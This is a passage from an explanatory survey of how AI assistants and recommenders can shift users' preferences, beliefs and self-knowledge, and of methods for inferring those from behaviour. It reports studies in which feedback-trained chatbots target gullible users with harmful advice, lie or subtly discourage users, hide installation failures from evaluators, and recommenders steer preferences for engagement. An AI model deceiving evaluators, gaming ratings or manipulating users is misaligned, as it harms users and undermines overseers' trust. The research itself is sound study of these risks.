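Only the advice situation clearly involves a change in how the user judges later replies, and Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. The therapy and politics users rewarded bad replies from the start, so the chatbot exploited their standards without changing them. The booking user came to believe something false, which counts as a change in θ only because a DR-MDP includes beliefs in the preference state. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training teaches chatbots to exploit flawed feedback than that it teaches them to change what people want.

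In their most worrying experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users in the therapy setting give good ratings to harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention that these users were gullible. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. A measure of influence that averages over all users could also miss this behaviour.

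Countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking situation the trained model replaced lying with subtler attempts to discourage the user from taking the trip.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. In theory, longer runs can make more influence worthwhile, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Training was unstable, and they concluded that their method did not optimise well enough. Carroll and colleagues' theorem describes optimal policies, which training may fail to find.

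### Evidence from real people

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly to earn heart emojis from users, who gave them to about 0.1% of messages. They built a model to predict these reactions and added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the score a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

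The chatbot became more "positive and bubbly", and when training put too much weight on heart reactions, it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. Training on real people's reactions can therefore change a chatbot and earn it more approval, but the higher approval doesn't show that the people changed, because users with fixed preferences might like a warmer chatbot.

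Real users can also give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when the distortion had affected the user's value judgments or actions. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage a chatbot to mislead people while discouraging some other kinds of influence. These are correlations, so they do not show that the distortion caused the ratings.

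The clearest evidence that a chatbot can change people is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was strongly relationship-seeking and joked, expressed emotion and talked about itself. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short weekday conversations over four weeks.

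In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They enjoyed the chatbot less over time while becoming more attached to it. A designer who trained a chatbot on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like it later.

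The measured influence also depends on the baseline. Sadness rose in every group by about 2 points a week, mostly because of the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Using the colder versions as the baseline subtracts the part of this rise that all groups shared. A group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once and returned a month later is closer to a baseline of doing nothing. An ordinary chatbot is not a stable baseline, because Kirk and colleagues found that models released from 2023 to 2025 became steadily more relationship-seeking.

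Kirk and colleagues chose how their chatbots behaved, so the trial does not show that a system would learn this behaviour from feedback. Meta's experiment shows learning from real feedback but does not measure preference change. Only the simulations include both learning from feedback and a measure of preference change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws a similar distinction in experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

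Researchers could add the missing measurement to a test like Meta's. A few weeks after randomly assigning people to the ordinary or the warmer chatbot, they could ask both groups to rate the same set of replies. If the groups' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, the warmer chatbot would have influenced its users' reward, with the ordinary chatbot as the default.

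## Separating a change of values from a change of belief or self-knowledge

Such a test could show that a warmer chatbot had influenced its users' reward, but not whether the users now cared about different things, believed different things, or knew more about their own tastes. In a DR-MDP, θ includes values, beliefs, and self-knowledge. An assistant has to tell changes in them apart, because it can help someone by correcting a false belief, but a new taste is not an error to correct.

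### Three parts of θ

Suppose a diner chooses between fish and pasta every evening. For this choice, we can split her preference state into three numbers, θ = (v, q, m).

Her values, v, are how much more she enjoys safe fish than pasta. They can drift, or an assistant can influence them, without her learning anything new. Their law of change is therefore a special case of the one for θ:

G(v′ | v, s, a)

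Her belief about the world, q, is the probability she gives to the fish being contaminated. When she receives news, e, she updates it with Bayes' rule:

q′ = q × P(e | contaminated) / P(e)

Her self-knowledge, m, is her estimate of v. She updates it after each fish dinner, where x is how much more she enjoyed that dinner than pasta, and k is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to a single meal:

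m′ = m + k(x − m)

When she orders, fish is worth m − L·q more to her than pasta, where L is how much worse contaminated fish would be than safe fish. Her actual taste, v, is not in this formula because she can act only on her estimate of it. If she knows her taste perfectly, m = v.

### The diner who stops ordering fish

The diner's chance of choosing fish is 0.8 in March and 0.2 in May. Under Boltzmann choice with b = 1, fish was worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than pasta in March and is worth 1.39 less in May, a fall of 2.77. An assistant that has no record of April could explain the fall in at least three ways, if contaminated fish is 5.5 worse than safe fish:

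| What happened in April | Values, v | Belief, q | Self-knowledge, m | Worth of fish in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | 1.39, then −1.39 | 0 | 1.39, then −1.39 | −1.39 |
| She read that the fish may be contaminated | 1.39 | 0, then 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 − 0.5 × 5.5 = −1.36 |
| She found out that she prefers pasta | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39, then −1.39 | −1.39 |

All three give a 20% chance of fish in May, so we can't distinguish them using only her choices in March and May. A record of her choices in April might help. If each fish dinner disappoints her by the same amount and k = ½, her chance of ordering fish falls to 50% after one dinner, 33% after two, and 20% after about seven. A newspaper report could lower it to 20% overnight.

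The explanations also make different predictions about what happens if the newspaper withdraws its report and she believes the correction. If the report had changed her belief, q returns to 0 and her chance of choosing fish returns to 0.8. If her taste changed or she discovered that she prefers pasta, the correction doesn't affect her chance of choosing fish.

Her later choices can't show whether her taste changed or she discovered it, because she is in the same state in May either way. The two cases differ in whether she enjoyed the fish in March. This matters if the assistant uses her initial reward, which favours fish if her taste changed, but pasta if she preferred it all along and was wrong about her own taste. A reward function learned from her choices in March would favour fish in both cases, so an assistant meant to protect someone's initial preferences may instead protect that person's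 early mistake about them.

How the assistant should help depends on why she now chooses fish less often. If the report was false, the assistant should tell her so. Telling her raises her chance of choosing fish from 0.2 to 0.8. Each fish dinner is worth 1.39 more to her than pasta, so she gains about 0.8 per evening on average. If the report was true, she is right to avoid the fish, and the assistant should look for a safe supplier. If her taste changed, it should stop recommending fish, at least if its aim is to serve her present values. If she lost interest after one badly cooked meal, it might suggest that she try fish again. An assistant that fits one reward function to her choices in May infers in all four cases that she dislikes fish, and stops offering it.

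Splitting θ can also remove a normative ambiguity. Judged by their choices alone, the diner in March and the diner in May want different dinners, so no policy is best for both. If only q changed, they disagree about a fact, and the assistant can serve both by checking the fish. Bob's case is harder because when he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he acquires false beliefs but may also come to care about different things, and correcting his beliefs might not reverse the change in what he cares about.

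### Can values change without new information?

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List model preference change by treating each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. The person prefers one option to another if its motivating properties rank higher than the other's in a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. Preferences change when the set of motivating properties changes, even if the person learns nothing.

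The diner, for example, has always known that serving fish means killing an animal. In March this doesn't affect her choices. In April, a conversation with a friend makes it matter to her, although the friend says nothing she didn't know. If the property counts for −2.77 once it motivates her, her choices change in exactly the same way as before.

Under the theory, a person is indifferent between two options with the same motivating properties, and adding a property to M cannot change the ranking of two options that both lack it. The diner's new concern for animals should therefore not change her ranking of pasta and salad, but it should make beef and chicken, as well as fish, less attractive. A report about contaminated fish would give her no reason to avoid beef. An assistant could distinguish a change of values from a change of belief by observing her choices among the other dishes.

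The theory can also cover some effects of wording. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. The wording may have changed which property mattered to them. But the theory doesn't predict which properties will motivate someone, and a modeller who can choose the properties freely could fit almost any choice.

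The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. In their theory, people want basic things such as health or the enjoyment of music, which they produce from goods, time, and accumulated skill and experience. Someone might listen to more music every year because past listening has made each further hour more rewarding, even though their tastes are the same. On this view, the diner still wants pleasant and healthy dinners, but she now thinks fish is a worse way to get them.

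This approach is useful because researchers can look for a change in prices, information or skill, whereas a change in tastes could explain any choice. The problem of influence remains, though, because an assistant can change a person's accumulated experience as easily as it can change θ, and the equations are the same whatever the variable is called.

Modelling Bob with a stable reward function also tends to favour one answer to whose judgment counts. If that function determines what he gets from each step, and his welfare is the sum, then showing him conspiracy theories counts as good for him because it makes him enjoy them more later. Using real-time reward leads to the same conclusion.

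### People who are still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models a person whose values are fixed but who has to discover them. In each round, the person asks for one of several options whose average rewards they don't know. The assistant sees the request and decides which option the person gets. The person then experiences the reward, which the assistant never sees.

If the person already knew their taste and asked for the best option more often than any other, the assistant's task would be easy. It could always provide whatever the person had asked for most often. The total expected loss would then stay below

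Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the worse options i

where μ is an option's average reward, f is how often the person asks for it, and the asterisk marks the best one. For a diner who asks for fish 80% of the time and pasta 20%, the denominator is 0.2. The assistant therefore serves the wrong dish at most five times on average, however many dinners there are.

The same strategy can fail permanently if the diner is still learning. Suppose she knows how much she likes pasta, has never tried fish, and always asks for the dish with the better average so far. If her first fish dinner is bad, she asks for pasta from then on, and the assistant serves it. If she would have preferred fish on average, neither of them ever finds out. Her repeated requests look like strong evidence that she prefers pasta, but they all result from one bad fish dinner.

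An assistant that knows she is still learning her own taste can avoid this by occasionally serving each dish, less often over time, and otherwise serving the one she has requested most. If she most often requests the dish with the best average so far, the average loss per dinner shrinks to zero. In simulations, assistants trained with a learning person first tried out options, then let the person choose, and finally settled on the option the person seemed to like. Assistants trained with someone who already knew their own taste skipped the first phase. The model has no penalty for overriding a request, but a real diner may object to getting fish when she ordered pasta.

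A better learner is not always easier to help. Suppose every meal is either good or bad, and a diner asks for the same dish again after a good meal and for the other one after a bad meal. If fish is good 80% of the time and pasta 40%, then left alone she will keep eating pasta a quarter of the time. But each request reveals whether she liked the last meal, so an assistant choosing her meals knows everything she has experienced and can choose as well as the best possible learner.

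*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without intervening, which depends on how the person learns. One model assumes only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then identify the best option by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last. But no method can infer how good the other options are. Someone who orders pasta every night has no regret whether they like pasta far more than fish or like the two equally.

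In the other model, the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. They then keep choosing worse options at a rate that reveals how much worse those options are. The observer can recover every difference in reward from the frequencies:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/b) × ln(number of choices of A / number of choices of B)

The average error shrinks to zero if the observer knows b and the person tries every option, but the overall level of the rewards stays unknown. The paper offers only conjectures about whether an observer can achieve particular guarantees for predicting the person's eventual choice probabilities.

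Convergence can be slow. Suppose the diner orders fish at 80% of her first hundred dinners, then learns that she prefers pasta and orders fish at 20% of the next nine hundred. She has then ordered fish 260 times in 1,000, and the formula gives a difference of −1.05 instead of the −1.39 that her later orders alone would give. The theorem also requires one fixed reward function, so it cannot show whether the early orders were mistakes or expressed a taste she has since lost.

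### People who are mistaken about the world

Someone can know their own taste and still choose badly because they have the facts wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* infers preferences, beliefs and planning habits together. It defines each possible person by a utility function, a prior belief about the world, a type of planner, a discount rate and a noise level, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the person's actions.

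In one example, someone walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café further on. If they probably thought the shop was open, the route suggests that they like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the route is not evidence of how much they like noodles. The method therefore infers the person's preference and belief together, and gives high probability to a strong liking for noodles combined with a false belief that the shop was open.

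The researchers showed this route to 40 people and a second route, which ended at a donut store, to 31 others, and asked for explanations. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than problems of self-control. For both routes, their three leading kinds of explanation matched the model's. This shows that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's in simple cases, but not that either are correct, because there was no real walker whose beliefs anyone could check.

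People who evaluate AI systems are also often mistaken because they see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF under this condition. Suppose a successful software installation is worth 10 to the evaluator and a failed one 0. An evaluator who sees an error message gives a rating of 0. If the system hides the message, an evaluator who then thinks success is 90% likely gives 9. Training on these ratings rewards hiding failures, even though the evaluator's values have not changed.

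A suspicious evaluator causes the opposite distortion. If they think a silent installation has only a 60% chance of having worked, they rate it 6. A system that succeeded can then raise its rating by producing a long report, even if the report lowers the result's value from 10 to 9. In both cases, RLHF that ignores the evaluator's limited view maximises how good the run looks, averaged over what evaluators see.

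The paper also shows that this average equals the true value if the evaluator knows the system's policy and reasons by Bayes' rule. If a system fails half the time and always hides its failures, an evaluator who knows this rates a silent installation 5, which is correct on average. But the policy keeps changing during training, so evaluators would have to keep updating their knowledge of it.

Forgetting can also cause false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts optimally on a decaying memory. At each step, the person recomputes their belief from everything they remember, so a memory that fades or changes can alter their beliefs about the past even without new information. In the simulated task, the person has to find an object in a room, remember it, and walk to the matching arm of a T-shaped maze. The method needed fewer than 100 observed steps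 to infer how quickly the person forgets.

This complicates the test of withdrawing the report. If the diner reads the correction and forgets it, she will go on avoiding fish, and an assistant might wrongly conclude that her taste has changed. A reminder would help her more than a new menu. Zhu and colleagues show that an assistant can learn to give direct advice to someone with severe memory decay and only a hint to someone who needs less help. However, their assistant already knows the task and the general form of the forgetting, which is a great advantage.

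*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) treats both the person's reward and their biases as unknown, where biases include limited knowledge and misunderstandings of the problem. Its assistant mainly gives advice by asking whether the person has considered a particular action. The person compares the suggestion with the best action they can think of, and the better the suggestion looks to them, the more likely they are to switch. A rejection can therefore mean either that the suggestion doesn't suit the person's goals or that they misunderstand it.

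The assistant learns most from suggestions that different kinds of people would respond to differently. If the diner refuses ordinary fish, the assistant could suggest fish that an inspector has just passed as safe. She is likely to accept if she was worried about contamination and to refuse if she no longer likes fish. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, De Peuter and Kaski found that this kind of advice led to better results than learning a reward function first and then taking over the decisions. An assistant that inferred the person's biases also did better than one that ignored them.

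### What choices alone cannot reveal

All of these methods work because they assume something about how the person thinks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why they need such an assumption. The paper models a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person reasons, including their biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy wants to infer both p and R.

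They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. The diner's orders are thus compatible with her loving fish, hating it or not caring what she eats. Someone who picks one of the compatible reward functions and acts on it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

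Scientists usually deal with too many compatible explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, because some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces the behaviour we see.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always picks the worst option.

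A sensible explanation must describe the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway their judgment of chocolate prices more than wine prices. A reversed explanation, like the one in which someone dislikes burgers and tends to choose what they dislike, is about as long as the sensible one. The paper uses examples to argue that sensible explanations are much longer than the shortest ones, and states this as a conjecture. It proves the rest, given a reasonable language for measuring length.

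So even the diner's return to fish after the report is withdrawn does not prove that only her beliefs changed. Her taste for fish could have changed with the news each time. We reject that explanation because we assume that news reports mostly change beliefs rather than tastes. This is one of the normative assumptions that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because they share many of these assumptions. Designers also have to make them, and can state which ones they are using.

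Economists have worked out which assumptions are enough to separate rewards from beliefs in particular models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models in which people plan ahead using a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about the results of each action. In each state, choices reveal only the differences between the long-run values of the actions. With ten states and three actions, that gives 20 numbers from which to infer the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, which by the review's count contain 321.

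| Assumption | What it makes recoverable | Problem in the diner's case |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is known | Beliefs, if they have a simple enough form | Her taste is part of what we want to learn |
| Beliefs match the actual probabilities | Rewards, with further restrictions | It rules out the false report |
| One action in each state has a known reward | The remaining rewards, if beliefs and discounting are known | Her liking for pasta may have changed too |
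| The same person acts in two sufficiently different environments | Rewards up to a constant, if beliefs are correct | Her taste must stay the same between them |

The first assumption suits professional tennis. A server wants to win the game, so researchers set the reward for winning at 1 and inferred what servers believe about the effect of aiming in different directions. The third assumption suits people reading a story in instalments, because they can always stop, and researchers can set the reward for stopping at zero.

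The second assumption, which economists call rational expectations, would lead to the wrong conclusion about the diner. If the fish is safe and the model assumes that she knows it, the only remaining explanation is that she likes fish less. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A commuter who has never heard of a shortcut, for example, would appear to dislike it.

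A wrong assumption may also go unnoticed. Rawat and Rust point out that a model that treats the wrong reward as known can fit past choices perfectly and still mispredict choices when circumstances change. An assistant changes circumstances whenever it offers something new, so a good fit to old data is weak evidence that its model of the person is right.

Observing the diner at a second restaurant would help the assistant tell whether her taste has changed. Suppose she is certain that the fish there is safe and that the two restaurants cook equally well. If she orders fish there 80% of the time, her taste is unchanged, and the whole fall of about 2.77 at the first restaurant comes from fear of contamination. But the assistant can't tell from her orders how likely she thinks contamination is, because a 50% chance of something 5.5 worse has the same effect as a 25% chance of something 11 worse.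 To separate q from L, the assistant has to ask her or vary the risk by a known amount.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for people who decide how closely to examine their options. In a benchmark case, a researcher can recover one of the model's two utility functions and the disutility the person assigns to attention from choices alone, even if the person's prior beliefs are wrong and unknown to the researcher. If those beliefs are unknown, the choices identify only some features of the other utility function. Once both utility functions and the disutility of attention are known, the researcher can infer the beliefs from the choices. Values and beliefs can therefore be separated in this model, but only if information other than the choices determines the rest of the second utility function.

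Another approach is to specify the evaluator's beliefs in advance. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes what a person wants by the values they attach to features of a run. One linear map turns these values into the true worth of each run, and another turns them into the feedback the person gives after seeing part of that run. A designer who knows both maps can infer the true worth from the feedback, provided that any two sets of values that produce the same feedback also produce the same true worth.

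That condition fails if the feedback never depends on a feature that matters. An evaluator who can judge whether code is readable but not whether it works gives no information about how much they value working code. The method also replaces the problem of finding out directly what the person wants with the problem of finding the right maps, in the hope that the second is easier.

### A joint state of world, preferences and beliefs

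In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran put preferences and beliefs into the state as separate variables. Their transition rule is

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, including the person's circumstances, and b is the person's belief about x. Their θ covers only preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, so it is narrower than the θ of a DR-MDP. The AI system chooses the action a. Designers choose the interaction structure m, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions. This m is unrelated to the diner's m. The three parts of the state can affect one another. For example, Kanwal and Tran report that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences.

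Separating b from θ allows designers to set different rules for each. The epistemic integrity constraint requires that the expected error in any belief that shapes preferences not increase from one step to the next. It applies to factual errors, not moral disagreements. An assistant that frightened the diner with a false report would violate the constraint, while one that corrected the report would satisfy it. A limit on total influence, if measured by the effect on her orders, would treat the two assistants the same, because each changes her chance of choosing fish by 60 percentage points.

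Honest evidence can move someone's belief away from the truth, so the constraint's verdict can depend on how we average her error. Suppose the fish is safe, the diner gives contamination a 10% chance, and the assistant can show her a test that is right 80% of the time. A clean result lowers her estimate to about 3%, but a false alarm raises it to about 31%. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, her error is 0.01 before the test and averages about 0.02 after it, so the constraint forbids showing her a useful test. If we instead average over her own uncertainty about whether the fish is safe, the expected error falls from 0.09 to about 0.075, and the constraint allows the test.

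The model doesn't represent self-knowledge separately, because b is a belief about the world, not about θ. A modeller would probably have to treat the diner's discovery that she prefers pasta as a change in θ. Under the limits on influence, that change would count against an assistant that encouraged her to try fish, just as if the assistant had changed her taste. Adding her estimate of her own taste as a fourth variable would avoid this, but the assistant would have to infer that estimate too.

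## Estimating how preferences change from interaction data

A designer who has decided what to include in θ still has to find out how it changes. The examples so far assumed known numbers, such as a 10% weekly chance that Alice lapses. In practice, a company has to estimate the family of reward functions, R_θ, and the transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), from logs of what its system did and how people responded. These are the two parts of a DR-MDP that nobody can write down in advance.

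### Comparing people in different preference states

Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure for estimating how preferences change from interaction data (Algorithm 1) in the appendix to their DR-MDP paper. It needs recorded trajectories from many people and a group of people who are now in different preference states.

1. The designer lists the preference states that people in the group are in now. This list is the estimate of Θ.
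2. For each θ on the list, the designer runs a reward-learning method on everyone in that state. The output is R_θ.
3. The designer fits the transition function to the recorded trajectories, using how often each world state, preference state and action led to each possible next pair of states.

Nobody can interview Alice before and after her lapse on the same day, so a designer can instead ask people who still want to eat well and people who no longer do, and treat their answers as her two reward functions. Clicks alone would not be enough, because people click only on what they see in their present condition, while R_θ also has to evaluate steps that happen in other conditions.

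This works only if people in the same preference state evaluate outcomes the same way and their preferences change with the same probabilities. Suppose half of all users never lapse and the other half have a 20% chance of lapsing each week. In the first week, 10% of users lapse. A designer who applies that rate to everyone predicts that 35% will still want to eat well after ten weeks, but the true figure is 55%. Including each person's susceptibility in θ would fix the error, but susceptibility is even harder to observe than a wish to eat well.

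The group must also include people in every preference state, and the trajectories must include every kind of transition. These conditions are least likely to hold for a new system. If only a new chatbot can produce a certain preference state, nobody is in that state before its release, although its designer may need to know about that state most.

Finally, Algorithm 1 assumes that the designer can observe θ. Real logs contain only behaviour.

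### Inferring preferences from histories

An earlier method does without that last assumption. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences at time t by a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item of content by a list of the same length, x. The item's value to the user is uₜ·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. At each step, the recommender shows the user a selection of items and the user picks one. The method has four steps:

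1. A neural network takes a user's past selections and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. A Boltzmann model of choice converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick next. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.
3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer starts from a real user's history. The new recommender offers a selection, the model simulates a choice, and the designer adds both to the history as if they had happened. Many repetitions give a distribution over the preferences that the new recommender would produce.
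4. The designer compares these preferences with ones that seem safe, and penalises the recommender for the difference.

The method learns from data how preferences change, but it assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices. If users start choosing more consistently for some other reason, the network may infer that their preferences have grown stronger. In tests with a somewhat wrong choice model, the network still estimated preferences about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, which designers could detect in real logs.

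The penalised recommender maximises

E[ Σ ( uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ u₀·xₜ + ν₂ uₜʳⁿᵈ·xₜ ) ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks, u₀ is the user's initial preferences, and uₜʳⁿᵈ is what the preferences would have become if the recommender had shown items at random. These three terms correspond to real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward, with the random recommender as the no-action policy. The designer still has to choose the weights ν₁ and ν₂, and adding the terms requires a common scale for the different preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as a way of hedging their bets about the value of preference change.

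### Results with simulated users

Because nobody can check estimated preferences against a real person's true ones, the 2022 experiments used simulated users. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Following an idea from economics, users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. Users also chose more predictably when their preferences were in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting their preferences into those regions.

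The table gives average totals for recommenders that learned by interacting with the simulated users directly.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans for the whole run | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
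| Plans for the whole run, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, planning for the whole run raised engagement by about 30%, but the result scored roughly zero under the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the long-term planner lost about 30% of its engagement and kept users much closer to both safe alternatives. Because the planner was trained to maximize the sum, its higher sum shows that training worked, but not that the sum is the right measure of what is good for users.

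A company could not safely train a recommender by trial and error on real people's preferences, so the more practical test trained the recommender on the learned model of users instead. The network learned from 7,500 ten-step histories produced by several recommenders. A penalised recommender trained on this model scored 15.5 with the true simulated users, almost as high as before.

The learned model was less reliable at measuring harm. It estimated a sum of 7.2 for the unpenalised recommender trained on it, but the true sum was 3.4. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a designer who relied on the estimate would have thought the unpenalised one much less harmful than it was. Real people are also likely to change in more complicated ways than these users, whom Carroll and colleagues designed so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them.

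### Rewards that vary over time

Another approach is to ignore the law of change at first and ask only which reward function a person had at each step. Behaviour alone leaves this almost completely open, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, show. They assume that a person's choices are noisy in the Boltzmann way and take future rewards into account. If πₜ(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s at time t, the rewards

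rₜ(s, a) = ln πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

explain the behaviour perfectly for any function ν that is zero after the last step. Here νₜ(s) is the value to the person of being in state s at time t, and the observer is free to choose it. Suppose someone walks to the gym every morning. With ν = 0, they enjoy each turn along the way for its own sake. With other choices of ν, they may care mostly about arriving. When rewards can change at every step, the observer has a new ν to choose at every step.

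Restricting how rewards can change makes the problem solvable. One way to do this is to look for the explanation with the fewest switches between reward functions. An algorithm for this starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single reward function can explain all the behaviour in it, then starts a new interval. Shehab and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds the smallest possible number of switches and runs in polynomial time.

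If Alice chose salad with probability 96% for fifty evenings and 50% for the next fifty, the algorithm would find one switch, after evening 50. The algorithm requires her exact probabilities to do this. An observer who has only her hundred choices must allow some error, or chance variation will look like further switches.

If her concern for health faded a little every evening, the fewest-switches explanation would need a switch every evening. A different restriction, which handles this better, assumes that every reward function is a weighted sum of the same few features and that only the weights change. Two features, such as health and pleasure, might then explain all hundred evenings. The observer doesn't have to name the features in advance, because the method searches for the smallest number of features that can explain the behaviour. This search is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues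 solve an easier approximation of it.

These restrictions are assumptions about people that the behaviour cannot confirm, because explanations with more switches or features fit it equally well. The model also assumes that people foresee how their own rewards will change and plan accordingly, which Alice may not do. Its output is a history of rewards, which could show that Alice's reward changed after evening 50 but not whether her assistant caused the change.

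### Preference modes

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) jointly estimates a person's reward functions and the transitions between them. The method assumes that a person has a small number of preference modes, or moods, each with its own reward function. For example, someone may normally want a self-driving car to let other cars merge. If another driver cuts in aggressively and the car has to brake, the person may get frustrated and want it to block the next driver who tries to cut in. A method that assumes one reward function treats this change as noise.

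To detect how experience changes a person's preferences, Bıyık asks them a sequence of questions. The person first watches a short scene, which sets the mood. They then choose between two or more ways the scene could continue, and the next question follows on from the one they chose. From many such sequences, the algorithm estimates a reward function for each mode the person can be in and how their experience moves them between modes.

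The order of the answers can distinguish moods from indifference. Suppose someone chooses the assertive option half the time and the cooperative option the other half. If they are indifferent and answer at random, two consecutive answers match 50% of the time. If their mood has a 90% chance of lasting until the next question, and their answer fits their mood 95% of the time, consecutive answers match 82% of the time.

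The method depends on the opening scene resetting the person's mood. That is plausible for frustration in traffic, but a short video won't return Bob to his natural preferences once he has been converted.

### What logs from one policy cannot show

If the assistant always soothes Alice's worries and she lapses in 30% of weeks, as in the earlier example, at least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Chance of lapsing if the assistant soothes her | If it doesn't |
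|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 30% | 30% |
| Drift and influence | 30% | 10% |

The logs contain data only for the first column of percentages, where the rows agree, so they would fit both explanations equally well however many weeks they covered.

Logs from a second policy that never soothes her would answer the question. With 500 weeks under each policy, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 20-point difference from zero.

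Varying the action is not enough if the assistant's reasons for soothing Alice are also related to whether she lapses. Suppose Alice is worried in half of all weeks and lapses in 30% of worried weeks and 10% of calm ones, whatever the assistant does. The assistant soothes her in 90% of worried weeks and 10% of calm ones. She will lapse in 28% of the weeks with soothing and 12% of the weeks without it, so soothing appears to add 16 percentage points to her risk even though it has no effect. An engineer could correct this by comparing worried weeks only with worried weeks, but the logs may not record her worry.

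If the assistant instead tossed a coin each week to decide whether to soothe, the share of worried weeks would be the same with and without soothing, and the lapse rate would be 20% in both. Randomisation removes the bias even if nobody knows that worry causes it.

A weekly coin toss measures the effect of one week of soothing, though. If soothing changes Alice only after four weeks in a row, a given four-week period will be all soothing only one time in sixteen, so the logs contain little evidence about that change. To measure slow influence, researchers have to assign people to different policies for months, which exposes some of them to the influence the researchers are worried about.

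### Estimating trust in a robot

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used this kind of randomisation to estimate a hidden human state. Participants supervised a simulated robot that moved objects from grocery shelves to a bin. For each object, the robot either asked the person to operate its arm or tried on its own, in which case the person could interrupt and take over. An obstacle made some trials harder. The robot asked for help at random, in 33% of hard trials and 10% of easy ones.

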